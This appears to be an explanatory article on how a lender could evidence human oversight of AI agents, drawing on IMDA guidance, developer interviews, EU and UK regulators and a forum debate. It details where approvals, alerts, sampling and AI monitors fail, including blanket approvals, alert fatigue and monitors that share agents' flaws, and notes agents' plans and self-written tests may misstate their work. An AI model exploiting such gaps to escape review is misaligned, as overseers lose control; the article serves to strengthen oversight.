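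The lender's evidence would be a dated list of each agent's permissions, showing who granted them and why. Someone should also tell an agent to do something forbidden and record whether the system blocks it. IMDA recommends this test before deployment.

### Which actions need approval

IMDA suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything above a user-set limit, such as a maximum purchase price. If 100 of the lender's 10,000 daily actions met these criteria, one person could review them all in five hours, at three minutes each.

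Approval thresholds have to cover totals as well as single actions. If refunds above 100 euros need approval and a fault makes an agent refund 40 euros to the same customer 30 times, the lender loses 1,200 euros without anyone receiving an approval request. A daily limit on total refunds per customer would prevent this.

Dayos, a Singapore software company in IMDA's case studies, sorts its internal IT requests into three tiers by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to act. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

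This division is sensible, but it depends on what "reversible" means. Dayos puts access requests in the first tier because it can withdraw the access later, but it can't take back what the person has already read.

An approval can also cover more than one action. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, requires the user's approval before it runs a command, but by default the approval is permanent for that project or command. CodeBuddy can require approval again if a later command looks suspicious. Even so, a log might contain one approval and hundreds of later runs that nobody reviewed individually. An inspector would need to know what each approval covered as well as when it was given.

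To show that the approver was in control, the lender needs much the same evidence as for a loan officer: what the approver was shown, how long they took, and whether they noticed planted errors. IMDA added override rates and response times to its framework in May 2026, and warns that a low override rate may signal rubber-stamping. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking for a written justification whether the person approves or rejects. This avoids the fault in the Polish profiling software, which required extra work only when the person disagreed with it. IMDA also recommends that the system refuse an action when it cannot reach the supervisor. The lender can test this by submitting a request when the supervisor is unreachable, for example at 3 a.m.

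### Alerts, samples and the power to stop

Alerts direct reviewers' attention to actions that look wrong. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. A rule catches 8 of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. The reviewer receives about 208 alerts, of which about 200 are false alarms. With 25 false alarms for every real one, many reviewers would start dismissing alerts without much thought.

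An alert can also come too late. An agent that takes ten seconds per step would mark the account overdue, add the fee, send the letter and report the customer in under a minute. The draft European oversight standard has a heading for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and this could be one. IMDA suggests that serious alerts might pause the agent until a person reviews them, while minor ones wait for a scheduled review. As evidence, the lender should record when each alert was raised, when someone opened it, what they did, and who chose the threshold.

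None of this reveals the two harmful actions that the rule missed. To find them, the lender has to sample, and it should sample whole tasks, because a reviewer who follows a case from the beginning can see the misread date. At 20 actions per task, the agents complete 500 tasks a day. Checking 20 random tasks for ten minutes each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If 25 of the day's tasks went wrong, the sample has about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one went wrong, the chance is 4 per cent, so sampling is much better at finding common faults than rare disasters. Useful evidence would include how the lender drew the sample, what the reviewer found and what the lender changed afterwards.

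A drill is the best evidence that a lender can stop its agents and undo their actions, which matters most when all other safeguards have failed. On an unannounced day, the person responsible orders all 50 agents to stop. The lender records how long the last one keeps working and which tasks are left half finished, then tries to reverse a day's late fees in a test copy. The lender can refund a fee and correct a credit record, but it can't undo another bank's decision to refuse a mortgage because of that record. Any action with such consequences belongs on the list of actions that need approval.

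### What developers checked and skipped

Software developers were among the first to use agents heavily. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 of them individually, for about an hour each. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years' programming experience. The researchers let the developers explain what oversight meant to them, and asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work.

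The developers put most of their oversight effort into the beginning and end of a task. Before the agent started, some listed things it must never delete, drafted a plan with it, or split the work into small pieces that were easier to test. Others kept the default settings. One said that a different team had set up the agents, so the person who oversees an agent may not control its limits.

Afterwards, the developers reviewed the changes and ran tests, more strictly when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code for "serious software engineering", while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations.

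The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never actively looked at its reasoning. They noticed trouble from signs such as an unusually long run. Even then, correcting the agent midway was unreliable, and one developer had to stop and start again.

The developers also took shortcuts in the final review. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and files for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

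These shortcuts can make a review look more thorough on record than it was. For example, a file can contain an approved plan, passing tests and a final approval even if nobody compared the plan with the code. The tests are weaker evidence if the agent also wrote them. Developers also said they had to review everything again after each correction because the agent might have changed something else, so a record should identify which version the person reviewed.

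The study relies on participants' own accounts and did not measure how many errors they missed. Of the 17 participants, 12 worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer, and most had generous computing budgets. Participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may explain why they saw little need to watch them. Watching so little would be much harder to justify for an agent that works unattended for hours.

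### What regulators have said

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its AI Act help site, explains that the Act's existing rules cover agents, which are not a separate category. The oversight duties will apply to high-risk agents on the same dates as to other high-risk systems. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

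Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a general-purpose agent would be high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them. The guidelines also mean that, under Article 25, an employer that uses an agent that was not high-risk to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then be responsible for the design duties in Article 14, even though it may have no engineers. The guidelines will not be binding even when final.

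The UK's ICO published a report on AI agents in January 2026. The ICO expects agents to increase the number of automated decisions and stresses that organisations remain responsible for data protection compliance. Its examples of poor design include systems with no measures to monitor or stop their activity. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, the report is explicitly not guidance or a formal regulatory position.

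Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued guidance on agentic AI in February 2026. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* reports that, in the AEPD's view, whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on a decision's effects and on how much meaningful human intervention there is. An agent's autonomy alone does not determine whether the article applies.

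The lender therefore has to work out which of its 10,000 daily actions significantly affect somebody. Looking up a balance does not, but reporting a missed payment to a credit agency might. For actions that do have a significant effect, the ICO's draft criteria rule out relying on checking only a sample afterwards.

IMDA's framework is much more practical than any of these texts, but it only makes recommendations. More than 60 companies commented on it before the May revision. Its case studies do not show how often the companies' reviewers caught errors. In the United States, the April 2026 guidance on banks' models does not cover agentic AI.

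### Evidence for each action, or for the limits?

Henri Sirkkavaara's *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission discussion forum, argues that organisations need evidence for every consequential action. An agent may have permission to read, export and delete data. Each step can look harmless but together they can amount to data theft, which testing the model beforehand would not reveal. Sirkkavaara wants the system to allow each consequential action, block it or refer it to a person, and to record the reason in a hash-linked log.

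The system would also record how uncertain its risk estimate is. A risk of 0.4 that could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 should go to a person sooner than one that lies between 0.35 and 0.45.

Remy Wehrung replied that the more important question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Wehrung thinks the people who design and deploy an agent should have to justify the authority they give it. Regulators do not supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes, and requiring permission for every action would make agents useless.

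Sirkkavaara answered that a deployer's written justification is an unverified claim until somebody can see what the agent did. Banks automatically score every transaction and send a small share of them to human reviewers.

The two largely agreed in the end that organisations need both records of what agents did and evidence of what they were permitted to do. An inspector can use the records to trace the misread payment date through to the credit report. The permissions show what the agents could do at worst, including things they have not done. Cost is also less of an obstacle than it first appears, because recording an action costs far less than reviewing it.

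Sirkkavaara's legal claim is weaker. Article 14 addresses providers and does not by itself require a person or a program to decide on each action, but Sirkkavaara treats it as a duty on deployers that summary figures cannot satisfy. Sirkkavaara also promotes Vaara, an open-source tool that produces the kind of evidence the post calls for. This does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the "necessary" properties against the law.

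### When another AI does the monitoring

If software scores all 10,000 actions, software also does most of the monitoring. In the forum thread on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Wehrung went further and proposed that AI agents could record the context of each decision and check whether a person had a real opportunity to intervene. AEPD president Lorenzo Cotino has argued that AI will need more human control but that supervision will have to be automated, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* (2026). IMDA also suggests using agents to monitor other agents, while keeping some human review in proportion to the risk.

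Under the AI Act, a model that monitors an agent can support human oversight, for example by helping people notice anomalies, but cannot replace it. Deployers must still assign people who can interpret the system's outputs, override them and stop the system. If one model approves another's actions and no person reviews either, there is no human oversight. Similarly, under data protection law, a loan refusal that two models agree on is still solely automated.

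The harder case is a person who sees only what the monitor flags. That person may set the thresholds, read the alerts and have the power to stop every agent, much as a manager supervises a large department. But the monitor may make the same mistakes as the agents. If the agents take 100 wrong actions a day and the monitor misses 10 per cent of them, 10 go unnoticed. If half of the wrong actions result from flaws that the monitor shares, at least 50 go unnoticed. One developer in the Microsoft study gave two agents the same task and trusted the result more when they agreed, but agreement is only reassuring if the two agents tend to make different mistakes.

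A monitor also cannot supply a person's judgement. As Mototsugu Shiraki replied to Wehrung, a monitor can verify that someone carried out an oversight step, but not why they made their decision, unless someone recorded the reasons at the time.

To claim this arrangement as human oversight, the lender should be able to show that a person regularly examines random tasks the monitor did not flag, and plants faulty sequences of actions in a test copy to check whether the monitor detects them. The records should also show that this person changed the monitor's settings or paused the agents when the monitor missed too many faulty sequences.
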